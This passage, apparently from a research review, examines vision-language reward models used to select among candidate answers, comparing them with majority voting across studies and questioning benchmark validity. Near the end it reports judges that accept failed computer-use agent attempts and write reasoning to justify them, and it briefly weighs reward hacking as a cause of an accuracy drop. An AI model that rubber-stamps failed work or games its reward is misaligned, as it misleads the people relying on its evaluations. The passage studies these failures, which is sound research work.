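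The gain was 4.0 points on MMMU, which covers university subjects, and 13.0 points on a version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image. Other generators also improved: Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 3.7 points, MiniCPM-V2.6 by 8.0 and InternVL2.5-78B by 5.9.

Only part of the gain from selection is due to the judge. A majority vote over eight candidates, which needs no judge, raised InternVL2.5-8B by 6.0 points to 38.8%, compared with a gain of 8.4 points when the judge selected the output. For MiniCPM-V2.6, the gains were 3.7 points with the vote and 8.0 with the judge.

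The table shows average accuracy for InternVL2.5-8B as the pool grows. Wang and colleagues trained the whole-answer judge on nearly the same data as VisualPRM, but with one label per solution instead of one per step.

| N | Majority vote | Whole-answer judge | VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| 8 | 38.8% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| 16 | 39.8% | 39.3% | 42.0% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
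| 64 | 40.9% | 40.4% | 43.5% |
| 128 | 40.9% | 39.7% | 44.0% |

VisualPRM keeps improving up to 128 candidates, but the first eight bring three quarters of its total gain and the next 120 add only 2.8 points. Its lead over the whole-answer judge grows from 1.5 points to 4.3. Its lead over majority vote is 2.4 points with eight candidates, falls to 1.7, and then rises to 3.1 with 128.

It is safer to conclude that the whole-answer judge stopped improving on InternVL2.5-8B than that reward hacking made it worse. With 128 candidates, its accuracy was the same as with eight, and majority vote overtook it. Accuracy fell between 64 and 128 candidates, which is consistent with reward hacking, but the drop was only 0.7 points, and the judge had also dipped at N = 16 before recovering. With MiniCPM-V2.6 as the generator, the judge's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 38.2%.

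The averages also don't show that VisualPRM scored below majority vote on DynaMath at every pool size. DynaMath poses each question in several variants, and the version used here gives credit only if the model gets all of them right. With 128 candidates, majority vote scored 22.6% and VisualPRM 19.4%.

### VRPRM's larger gains and the missing ceiling

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, report far larger gains. Their judge writes a short analysis of the whole solution before scoring the steps, and it also averages the step scores. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, and trained it on about 5,600 labelled steps, then by reinforcement learning on 40,000 further examples.

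By choosing among eight candidates from InternVL2.5-38B, this judge raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.88% to 72.00%. On LogicVista, a set of visual logic questions, it raised accuracy from 49.89% to 83.67%. VisualPRM reached an average of 52.71% with the same generator.

Only the new judge's result stands out. The results without selection and with VisualPRM look consistent with Wang and colleagues' figures for this generator, which average 48.5% and 54.1%, respectively, over the same six benchmarks.

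A report of a gain this large should include the oracle's accuracy, because no judge can pick a right answer that isn't in the pool. Chen and colleagues plot the oracle for InternVL2.5-8B on four benchmarks but give none for InternVL2.5-38B, so the paper doesn't show how close 72.00% is to the ceiling for that pool. The judge would have closed 89% of the gap between a single answer and the oracle if the ceiling were 75%, but only 56% if it were 90%.

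A high ceiling for selection is plausible on multiple-choice questions because eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time. But a right answer reached by guessing often comes with poor reasoning, so a judge that checked only the reasoning would have trouble finding it.

A judge that can solve the question itself can look for the candidate that agrees with its own answer, which makes judging easier. This may explain part of VRPRM's success, because Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is newer than the generators it judged. Chen and colleagues don't report its accuracy when it answers the benchmark questions directly. If it scored above 72%, asking it for the answer would be more accurate and take less compute than asking it to choose among eight candidates. The gain from selection would still be real, but we would learn little from it about judges that are no better at the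 task than the generator.

The judge's training prompts also included the correct answer, but according to the paper, it receives only the image, the problem and the candidate solution during best-of-N. A rerun that reports both the oracle and the judge's own accuracy would make the result much easier to interpret.

### The same judge with other generators

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tested VisualPRM on generators from the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families. VisualPRM's gains were often smaller than Wang and colleagues had found. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both groups tested, the gain was 2.1 points instead of 3.6 on MMMU and 0.3 instead of 2.5 on MathVista, a set of maths questions about charts and diagrams. Ong and colleagues prompted the generators to describe the image before reasoning about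 it, which may have made the solutions less like those in VisualPRM's training data.

On MMMU, the other three generators did worse with VisualPRM than without it. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 66.0% to 62.4%, and the two Gemma models lost about half a point each. Accuracy below that of a single sample would normally suggest that the judge has a blind spot, but that inference holds only if the single answer and the pool were sampled with the same settings. Majority vote, which uses no judge, also lowered Gemma3-12B's MMMU score, from 57.7% to 55.7%, so the pool itself may have been worse than the baseline answers. Ong and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a random pick from the pool, which would show whether it was.

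The same problem affects the large gains. On PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract visual puzzles, VisualPRM raised Gemma3-27B from 50.8% to 64.8%, but majority vote reached 69.8% without a reward model. Ong and colleagues take gains like VisualPRM's as a sign that process reward models bring out reasoning ability that ordinary decoding leaves unused, but here sampling alone brought out most of that ability.

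Ong and colleagues also trained their own judges. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, and o4-mini checked each step, including the steps that describe the image. About 86% of the errors it found were in those descriptions. When they left the description errors out of the training data, best-of-N accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points for the two smaller generators in that comparison and by less than 2 for the two larger ones.

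The next table averages their results over MMMU, MathVista and two puzzle benchmarks. VisualPRM averages its step scores here, while Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, the larger of the new judges, scores each solution as a whole.

| Generator | Single answer | VisualPRM | Majority vote | Qwen-VL-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2% | 50.5% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7% | 50.2% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
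| Gemma3-27B | 51.3% | 56.9% | 59.7% | 59.6% |

VisualPRM trails the vote by about 3 points for every generator, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. The new judge beats the vote for the two smaller generators and ties with it for the largest. It also does 2 to 3 points better when it scores whole solutions than when it averages step scores, even though it was trained on steps. So scoring steps isn't always better than scoring whole answers, though the earlier results might suggest it is.

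### When a judge beats the vote

*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* also has mixed results. On MathVista, majority vote beat best-of-N by 4 to 7 points for three open generators. Best-of-N beat majority vote by 1.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 211 questions, so those two leads would be about three and nine questions.

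On MMMU, a Gemini 2 model was the judge. Its choices raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 38.1% to 47.1%, compared with 45.2% for the vote. For the other two open generators, its choices were about 2 points less accurate than a single reasoned answer, or roughly four questions on a sample of this size. The Gemini judge also rated answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, raising accuracy from 61.4% to 67.6%, compared with 62.5% for the vote. A model judging answers from its own family can evidently do much better than InternVL2.5-8B did.

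Selection did little for questions that mainly test perception. On MMBench, the paper's counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B add up to 132 right answers out of 162 without any special method, 129 with best-of-N and 140 with majority vote. If a generator misreads an image the same way every time, the pool may contain no right answer to select.

Li and colleagues suggest that whether a judge beats majority voting varies from study to study because a judge helps most when the generator's majority is often wrong. On their hard questions, their trained judges beat the vote, but a scorer that needed no training and used only log-likelihoods also beat it, by 9.2 points. On MathVista and MMMU, where agreement is a good sign of correctness, their judge was useful only for weighting the votes.

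Weighted voting also makes better use of a larger pool. In Usman and colleagues' experiments, a vote weighted by their VisConf score was more accurate with 16 candidates than a plain vote with 32, for all three generators. Picking the single candidate with the highest score gained much less from extra candidates. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its accuracy rose only from 51.0% with eight candidates to 51.2% with 32. With InternVL3-8B, accuracy using LookBack, an older score based on the generator's token probabilities and its attention to the image, fell from 58.2% to 57.8% over the same range but stayed above the 56.6% for a random pick.

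Accuracy can also dip slightly on video tasks as candidates are added. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) tested two judges on VideoMME, a set of questions about videos, with candidates from Qwen3-VL-8B. With eight candidates, both judges modestly beat majority vote, though one lost a little accuracy between four and six candidates. The test left out questions where the candidates were all right or all wrong, since selection can't change those results. This makes the gains look larger than they would on the full benchmark. If half the questions were left out, a 4-point gain on the rest would be a 2-point gain overall.

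### Small pools, ordinary candidates and familiar questions

A pool of eight candidates is too small to expose a rare blind spot in the judge. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong but always gets the top score, and such outputs are equally likely on every question. A pool of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing one, so the blind spot can lower accuracy by at most 0.8 points, which is easy to miss in a benchmark of a few hundred questions. That chance rises to 12% with 128 candidates and 63% with 1,000. VisualPRM's steady improvement up to 128 candidates is therefore good evidence against common blind spots on these benchmarks but weak evidence against rare ones.

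The candidates were also ordinary, in that nobody had trained the generators to score well with the judge or edited their answers to mislead it. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing unusual candidates when they raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, which makes the generator's word choices more random. Accuracy with eight candidates fell from 41.1% to 38.6%, which they attribute to worse answers in the pool. VisualPRM may also have ranked the stranger answers less well, but separating the two causes would require the accuracy of a random pick and of the oracle at each temperature.

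Finally, many of the tests resemble the judges' training data:

- **VisualPRM.** Its training questions include several sets of geometry and other maths problems, and most of its test benchmarks are maths. Ong and colleagues say this overlap makes its good results there unsurprising. They mean similar kinds of problem, and neither paper counts questions that appear in both training and test sets. InternVL2.5 models wrote the training solutions, and four of the six generators in the main test come from that family.
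- **VRPRM.** Chen and colleagues took their training examples from VisualPRM's data, and all three of their test generators are InternVL2.5 models. The results therefore can't show whether the large gains carry over to another family.
- **Ong and colleagues' judges.** About two thirds of their training examples are abstract puzzles from a set called RAVEN, and some of their largest gains are on PuzzleVQA. Their training data contained only elementary maths, yet they still improved on harder maths benchmarks.

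Resemblance can't explain all of the gains, because VisualPRM helped MiniCPM-V2.6, from an unrelated family, almost as much as it helped InternVL2.5-8B. It also improved some generators' results on abstract puzzles, which its training data did not include.

Baxevanakis and Yang (2026) provide a better test on unfamiliar questions in *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*. They used the EXAMS-V validation set, which has 4,651 school exam questions in 11 languages, shown as images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B each generated eight candidates per question. A judge could overrule the most common answer only when it had four or fewer of the eight votes.

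One judge, Ong and colleagues' Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, raised accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 65.60% to 66.05%, a difference that could easily be chance. For Qwen3.5-4B, it corrected 51 wrong answers and replaced 55 right answers with wrong ones. The gap between its first and second choices was almost the same for the corrections as for the new errors, so a larger gap did not indicate that the judge's choice was better than the vote's.

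The other judge was the generator itself, prompted to rate each solution's relevance, use of the image and logic. It made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by about half a point. It gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct solutions an average score of 0.713 and the incorrect ones 0.687, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 40% of the solutions with a perfect score were correct.

Increasing the pool from 8 to 16 candidates added 0.15 points for Qwen3.5-4B under majority vote. Letting each candidate run to 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024 added 3.7 points, because many solutions had stopped before giving an answer. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning from best-of-N selection may likewise come from having more chances to get a finished answer.

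## Whether a judge's test score predicts how well it selects

The choice of judge matters because the same judge can do better than majority vote on one generator's outputs and worse on another's. Running a full selection test for every available judge takes a lot of compute. A reward-model benchmark takes less, and measures how often a judge prefers the better of two responses. Higher benchmark scores go with better selection when the judges differ widely in strength, but among judges of similar strength, the one with the higher score can select worse.

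### How the benchmarks score a judge

Each item in a typical reward-model benchmark has a prompt with an image and two responses, one known to be better than the other. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better response, and random guessing gives 50%. The meaning of an accuracy score depends on where the pairs come from.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,250 deliberately difficult pairs of answers for *VL-RewardBench*. About three fifths test whether a judge notices errors about what an image shows, and the rest cover reasoning and general requests. To find hard pairs, they had four small vision-language models judge a large collection and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. After people checked the labels, 932 pairs remained. The other 318 test reasoning and were made from answers by commercial models.

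This filtering pushes some scores below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, got 28.3% of the final pairs right, the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B got 39.5%, and GPT-4o got 65.8%. Gemini models scored above 95% on pairs drawn at random from the same kinds of task. A judge that scores 40% on VL-RewardBench is therefore not necessarily worse than random selection in an ordinary candidate pool.

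*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers in six areas: correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Its knowledge and maths pairs resemble the choices a judge faces in best-of-N. Each contains a right and a wrong answer from ten that one model wrote to the same question. Experts then discarded about 40% of these pairs because the right answer came with flawed reasoning. The best judges of early 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72% overall.

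The successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3%, GPT-5 72.2% and GPT-4o 59.7%. Human experts agreed with each other on more than 90% of the pairs.

These averages are too optimistic for best-of-N, where all the candidates come from one generator. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from two different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Two outputs from one model tend to differ in small ways, and the judge can't use a difference in quality between models to choose between them.

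A judge's average score can also hide a large bias toward one format. GPT-5 scored 70.2% on the reasoning pairs. When one answer was text and the other had images, it was right 88.2% of the time if the better answer had images and 38.9% if the better answer was text. In a pool that mixes the two formats, it would probably pick answers with images too often.

The scoring format also affects a judge's test score. In October 2026, *VIEScore2* reported that GPT-5.6-terra, a newer model than GPT-5, reached 61.4% on the image-generation pairs when it gave each image its own score. GPT-5 had a higher result when it compared the images directly. GPT-5.6-terra gave both images the same score in 285 of the 1,000 pairs.

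In newer benchmarks, the judge picks the best of several responses. Yang and colleagues had people rank eight models' answers to each of 240 image prompts. For 495 video questions, they ranked answers from 19 models by combining about 94,000 human comparisons. In the main test, the judge picks the best of four of these answers.

A judge that does better than another on pairs of responses can do worse on the four-way image test. Yang and colleagues' own judge scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, which uses pairs, against GPT-5's 75.0%. On the four-way test it scored 62.5% against GPT-5's 87.1%, though GPT-5 had written some of the answers in that test. A cleaner comparison is between two judges built from the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with the same training data. The judge that scored each response separately did better on VL-RewardBench than the one that read all the responses together (67.4% to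 63.6%), but worse on the four-way test (49.6% to 58.8%).

### Evidence that scores predict selection

Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether VL-RewardBench scores predict how well judges perform in best-of-N selection. Two generators, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Six generative judges then chose among the answers. The linear correlation between a judge's VL-RewardBench accuracy and its success in selection was 0.946 for the first generator and 0.914 for the second. The strongest judge, GPT-4o, raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 35.7% to 52.5%.

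The correlation of 0.914 is based on only six judges, so a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.40 to 0.99. The relationship is very likely positive, but it could be much weaker than 0.914. The benchmark also takes some of its reasoning pairs from MMMU-Pro, so the two tests overlap in subject matter.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on more varied tasks. They had seven judges each choose among eight candidates in knockout tournaments, on four tasks with two generators each. The correlation between a judge's benchmark score and how well it selected was above 0.8 in all eight comparisons, but these results are not independent because the judges were the same each time. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on a test of how well pictures match their prompts, and GPT-4o improved from 32% to 45% on visual reasoning. For text-only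 work, *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026) also reports a high correlation between benchmark scores and performance in later use, including best-of-N.

Some evidence points the other way. *ViLBench* reports that stronger vision-language models don't necessarily make better reward models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a more telling experiment in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*. They built five judges by combining the weights of a text-only reward model with those of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, then tested each judge with and without the image.

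Without the image, the five judges scored 11 to 15 points lower on VL-RewardBench, and all fell below 50%. But on the standard version of MMMU-Pro, all five selected slightly better without the image, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. For example, the judge with the highest VL-RewardBench score went from 30.3% to 32.1%, compared with 29.2% for a random pick. Gains this small could be due to chance, but given a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench scores and selection performance, we would have expected a clear loss.

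On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the same judge's selection accuracy fell from 58.8% to 36.2% when the image was removed, well below the 48.2% for a random pick. VL-RewardBench mostly tests whether a judge notices visual errors, so its scores seem to predict how well a judge selects when visual errors decide which answer is right. Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that coherent text matters more than the image on standard MMMU-Pro.

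A higher benchmark score may not make much difference in training, either. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, used several judges to label training pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Two of the judges scored 51.0% and 71.8% on VL-RewardBench, averaged over its three categories. The models trained on their labels scored within two points of each other on three tests of open-ended answers and almost the same on a fourth (4.1 and 4.2).

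### Judges with the same score that select differently

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, by Li and colleagues, challenges benchmark scores most directly. It uses unusually simple judges, each of which combines the numbers in one intermediate layer of an unmodified Qwen3-VL model into a score. The smallest version trains only 2,048 weights. Instead of human preferences, the judges learn from web captions and altered copies of them, such as one that changes a red fence to a blue one. They learn to score the original higher. The judge built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o.

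Li and colleagues then trained two judges on different parts of the same data. The first was trained on altered captions where CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image, missed the change, and the second on those where CLIP detected it. On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the judges scored almost the same, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the first judge scored lower than the second on pairs about invented or misdescribed content (72.0% against 78.4%) but higher on reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%).

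The two judges look interchangeable on the first benchmark but not on the second, so one lesson is that relying on a single average can mislead.

For the selection tests, Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters each wrote 16 candidates for each of 2,500 prompts. The prompts included 500 from each of four datasets (two captioning sets, MathVista and MMMU) and 500 hard questions that Claude wrote about photographs. Li and colleagues compared their judges with majority vote, a random pick, the oracle and several other simple rules. They ran each test with a single random seed, so small differences may not appear in a rerun.

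Majority vote beat the judge on MathVista and MMMU, but the result on the hard questions depended on the generator:

| Selection rule | 2B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Log-likelihood | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Judge built on the 2B model | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Judge built on the 8B model | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Oracle | 94.0% | 88.4% |

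Most of the 8B generator's candidates often shared the same wrong answer. On average, 85% of its candidates agreed, whether right or wrong, so voting scored only 2 points higher than a random pick. Both judges did much better than the vote. With the 2B generator, the judges and the vote scored too closely to tell which was better.

Most of the lead over the vote seems to come from using a second model to score the candidates at all. The log-likelihood rule picks the candidate to which the 2B model assigns the highest probability, and it needs no training as a judge. With the 8B generator, the trained judges were not significantly better than this rule. Models from a single family generated and checked the hard questions, so the result may not hold for other hard questions.

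Multimodal RewardBench was not useful for choosing between the two trained judges. The 8B judge scored higher than the 2B judge on the benchmark's five categories (65.8% to 60.2%) but was 3.6 points worse at selecting the 8B generator's answers. The overall score is higher for the 2B judge, which was the better choice for that generator, but for a reason unrelated to the task. A preference about response length gave the 2B judge 99.8% on the bias questions and the 8B judge only 19%.

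### A judge trained on the generator's own mistakes

The judges trained on altered text did not help select better captions. Li and colleagues used the CHAIR metric to measure the share of captions that mention at least one object missing from the image. Averaged over the four combinations of generator and captioning set, the share was 37% when the generator wrote a single caption by always taking the most probable next token. It was 39% for a random pick from the 16 candidates and almost 40% for captions picked by the judge built on the 8B model. The share was below 8% for the oracle's picks, so the pools contained many better captions.

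These judges could still recognise the kind of error they had trained on. When Li and colleagues added copies of captions to the pools, each altered to contain a single error, every judge ranked the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. Choosing the most accurate of 16 real captions is a different task because the captions differ in many ways at once. The score gap between an original and its altered copy was often smaller than the ordinary spread of scores in the pool.

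Li and colleagues therefore changed the training pairs. They used automatic checks to label the generators' own candidates as right or wrong, then trained a new judge on 3,462 pairs, each containing a right and a wrong candidate for the same prompt. About 70% of the pairs were answers to questions and the rest were captions.

The new judge lowered the share of captions with invented objects to 32%, 5.1 points below the share for the single caption (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). Its training pairs came from the same pools as the test, so the result from a second version, trained without any pairs from one of the captioning sets, is more informative. That version lowered the share on the excluded set by 4.1 points (1.1 to 6.9).

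The new judge was the only one of the three judges that improved the captions, but a developer choosing by VL-RewardBench score would have rejected it. It scored 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the judges trained on altered captions.

CHAIR both labelled the caption pairs and measured the improvement, so the judge may have learned CHAIR's quirks as well as real accuracy. The metric counts only certain common objects and ignores wrong colours, numbers and actions. A caption can also score well by mentioning fewer things. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the captions mention fewer absent objects, and that they would need a separate metric to show that the captions are better overall.

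Training a judge on checked candidates doesn't always lower its benchmark accuracy. A judge built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 68.0% on VL-RewardBench after training on altered captions, and 69.0% after further training on checked candidates. Li and colleagues don't report how well the final judge selects.

The test on Qwen-Image's pictures was set up the same way. The table shows how each selector compared with a random pick when an object detector checked whether the pictures had the right objects, in the right number, colour and position.

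| Selector | Change from random pick |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on altered captions (2B) | −6.5 points |
| Judges trained on pictures from altered prompts | +2.5 points |
| CLIP | +3.0 points |
| Judge trained on checked pictures (8B) | +5.4 points |
| Oracle | +19.1 points |

The confidence interval for the worst judge, which had never trained on pictures as responses, runs from −11.6 to −1.6 points, so a blind spot is a more likely explanation than bad luck. For the best judge, the interval runs from +0.5 to +10.3, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. As with the captions, the same detector labelled the training pairs and graded the result.

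### Why both findings can hold

The studies with high correlations compared judges of very different ability. Models from 2024 ranged from 28% to 67% on VL-RewardBench. Across a range that wide, general ability affects both benchmark scores and selection, because a model that sees and reasons well can spot the worse response in a benchmark pair and can also work out which of eight answers is right. Li and colleagues compared judges with benchmark scores a few points apart, and those differences had more to do with the training pairs than with ability. Benchmark scores therefore predict selection much less well among judges with such similar scores.

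A correlation shows that judges with higher test scores select better from the same pool, but not whether any of them is worth using. Depending on the pool, even the best judge may do worse than a majority vote.

Suppose a judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one 75% of the time, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If only one of eight candidates is right, the judge picks it about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. A vote for the most common answer never picks it if the seven wrong candidates agree. If four of the eight are right and the four wrong ones all differ, the judge picks a right answer about 83% of the time, while the vote always does. The same judge, with the same benchmark accuracy, can therefore select far better or clearly worse than the vote, depending on the candidates.

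Real pools mix both situations, in proportions that vary with the generator and the task. Measuring those proportions requires a sample of the generator's own answers to questions with known correct answers, which a fixed set of pairs doesn't provide.

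## Responses unlike the judge's training data

A judge learns from pairs of answers that particular models wrote and particular people or programs labelled. The candidates it later chooses from may differ from those answers in length, style or kind of mistake. A response of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data is called out-of-distribution. A judge can misjudge such a response even when the image clearly shows whether it is correct, because training may have taught the judge to score the text alone.

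### How a judge learns to ignore the image

A developer might make training pairs for chart questions by having a model insert mistakes into correct answers. If the model usually inserts a mistake as an extra remark, such as a comment on a trend that the chart doesn't show, a judge can rank nearly every pair correctly by penalising extra remarks, without checking them against the chart. That rule fails on a pool where the wrong answer is just "25" and the right one includes a harmless comment about the axis.

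More training on the same pairs is unlikely to help, because the Bradley–Terry loss has a small gradient on pairs that the judge already ranks correctly by a wide margin. For each pair, the gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.018 when the right answer leads by 4. Once the judge uses a text pattern to rank most pairs correctly by a wide margin, training on those pairs does little to teach it to read the image.

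Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Devil Is in the Details* that judges learn text patterns first because useful features are harder to find in an image, which holds far more fine detail than a short answer. Their own test only partly supports this. Cutting each image into more pieces, so that the judge saw finer detail, modestly raised accuracy on unfamiliar data for two of their three judges, but going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced the reliance on text.

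### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Li, Wen and colleagues built scalar reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model from 2024. They trained each one on a single set of preference pairs. All three sets contain questions about images and requests for descriptions, but their makers produced the pairs in different ways:

- For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated four responses to each of 79,258 training prompts.
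- For POVID, the rejected responses are standard answers with invented content inserted (16,336 prompts).
- For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in models' responses (5,265 prompts).

The researchers then tested every judge on held-out pairs from all three sets, with no images shared between training and testing. The table shows how often each judge preferred the better response.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
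|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The POVID judge ranked every familiar pair correctly but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A judge trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8% on the other two sets, compared with 79.3% for the judge trained on all the VLFeedback prompts.

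Li, Wen and colleagues then trained judges on the same pairs with the images removed. On familiar data, these text-only judges scored 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5%, an average of 1.2 points below the judges that saw the images. They did poorly on unfamiliar data, so the patterns they had learned were specific to each dataset.

A text-only judge's success shows that a shortcut exists, but a judge trained with images might not use it. To check, Li, Wen and colleagues tested judges trained with images while hiding the images. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 2.8 points on average, so the judges hardly needed the images there.

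Length is one such shortcut. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would, ignoring ties, be right on about 68% of POVID's pairs and 32% of RLHF-V's. But length can't be the main shortcut, because the text-only judges lost little accuracy on test pairs balanced for length. In POVID, the inserted errors often came with unrequested details. When the researchers slightly reworded the two responses in one such pair, both the text-only and image-reading judges ranked them wrongly.

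They also used each text-only judge to divide the unfamiliar test pairs into those it ranked correctly and those it didn't. On average, the matching image-reading judge was 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only judge got wrong. Part of that gap is probably because two judges that start from the same model and train on the same pairs tend to fail on the same hard cases, whether or not they use the image.

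### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The proposed remedy trains two judges side by side from the same starting model, one with images and one without. The text-only judge's loss on a pair shows how poorly text alone predicts the preference, and it sets the weight of that pair in the main judge's training:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss).

Suppose the main judge has a loss of 0.45 on each of two pairs. The text-only judge has a loss of only 0.05 on the first pair, which gives that pair a weight of 0.10. It gets the second pair wrong, with a loss of 1.35, which gives that pair a weight of 0.75. The second pair therefore counts 7.5 times as much in training. The developer discards the text-only judge after training, so the remedy adds no compute when the main judge is used.

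Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. On unfamiliar data, the version with 2 billion parameters gained 6.4 points and the version with 4 billion gained 6.8.

Li, Wen and colleagues tested judges on selecting answers as well as judging them. InternVL2-8B generated 64 candidate answers for each item in three sets of open-ended questions, each judge picked one answer per item, and GPT-4o graded the picks. Of the three sets, MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests whether answers are consistent with the image.

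| Judge | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The standard judges did clearly worse than no selection in two cases: the POVID judge on LLaVA-Bench and the RLHF-V judge on MM-Vet. If the unselected answers came from the same sampling settings as the pool, these judges must have systematically overrated some kind of bad answer. Every reweighted judge beat its standard counterpart on all three tests, and none did worse than no selection, though two beat it by only about a point or less. Li, Wen and colleagues also report that the reweighted judges made better use of larger pools.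 However, the grader is also a vision-language judge and may make some of the same mistakes.

A judge's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs poorly predicted how well it selected answers. The RLHF-V judge averaged 71.3% on the other two datasets and the POVID judge only 53.9%, but the POVID judge chose better answers on MM-Vet.

Text-only data can still help a visual judge. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a judge first on text preferences, then on pairs with a caption in place of the image, and finally on pairs with images. It chose among eight candidates from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and now old model. The generator's LLaVA-Bench score was 66.7 without selection, 73.6 with a judge trained only on the image pairs, and 82.0 with the judge trained in all three stages. On a hallucination test, the share of answers with invented content was 55.0%, 47.9% and 40.6%, respectively. *BaseReward*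 also found that text-only pairs improve a visual judge, although it tested judging and reinforcement learning, not selection. Text-only pairs probably differ from flawed image pairs because they teach preferences that really depend on the text, whereas a flawed image pair rewards the judge for ignoring the image.

### Judges that approve too much

A computer-use agent is a model that operates websites or desktop programs by clicking and typing. The record of one attempt, called a trajectory, can contain dozens of screenshots and actions. General-purpose vision-language models often judge these records without special training, and they tend to accept failed attempts.

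Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency agreement bias. They collected about 1,300 agent trajectories from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The agents succeeded on 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks, according to scripts that check the final state of the website or computer. Each judge saw the screenshots and actions and labelled the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure, with partial success counted as failure.

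The paper's summary gives 50% as the low end for detecting failures, but some individual models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Lite flagged 34% of failures and GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 40%. Both accepted 96% of successes, so reporting only that figure would make them look excellent. GPT-5, the best judge in the study but now well behind the strongest models, still accepted 22% of failures.

In one example, the task is to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searches for the product and adds the first result to the cart, but it never sorts by price or checks out. The judge accepts the attempt and writes a chain of reasoning to justify it.

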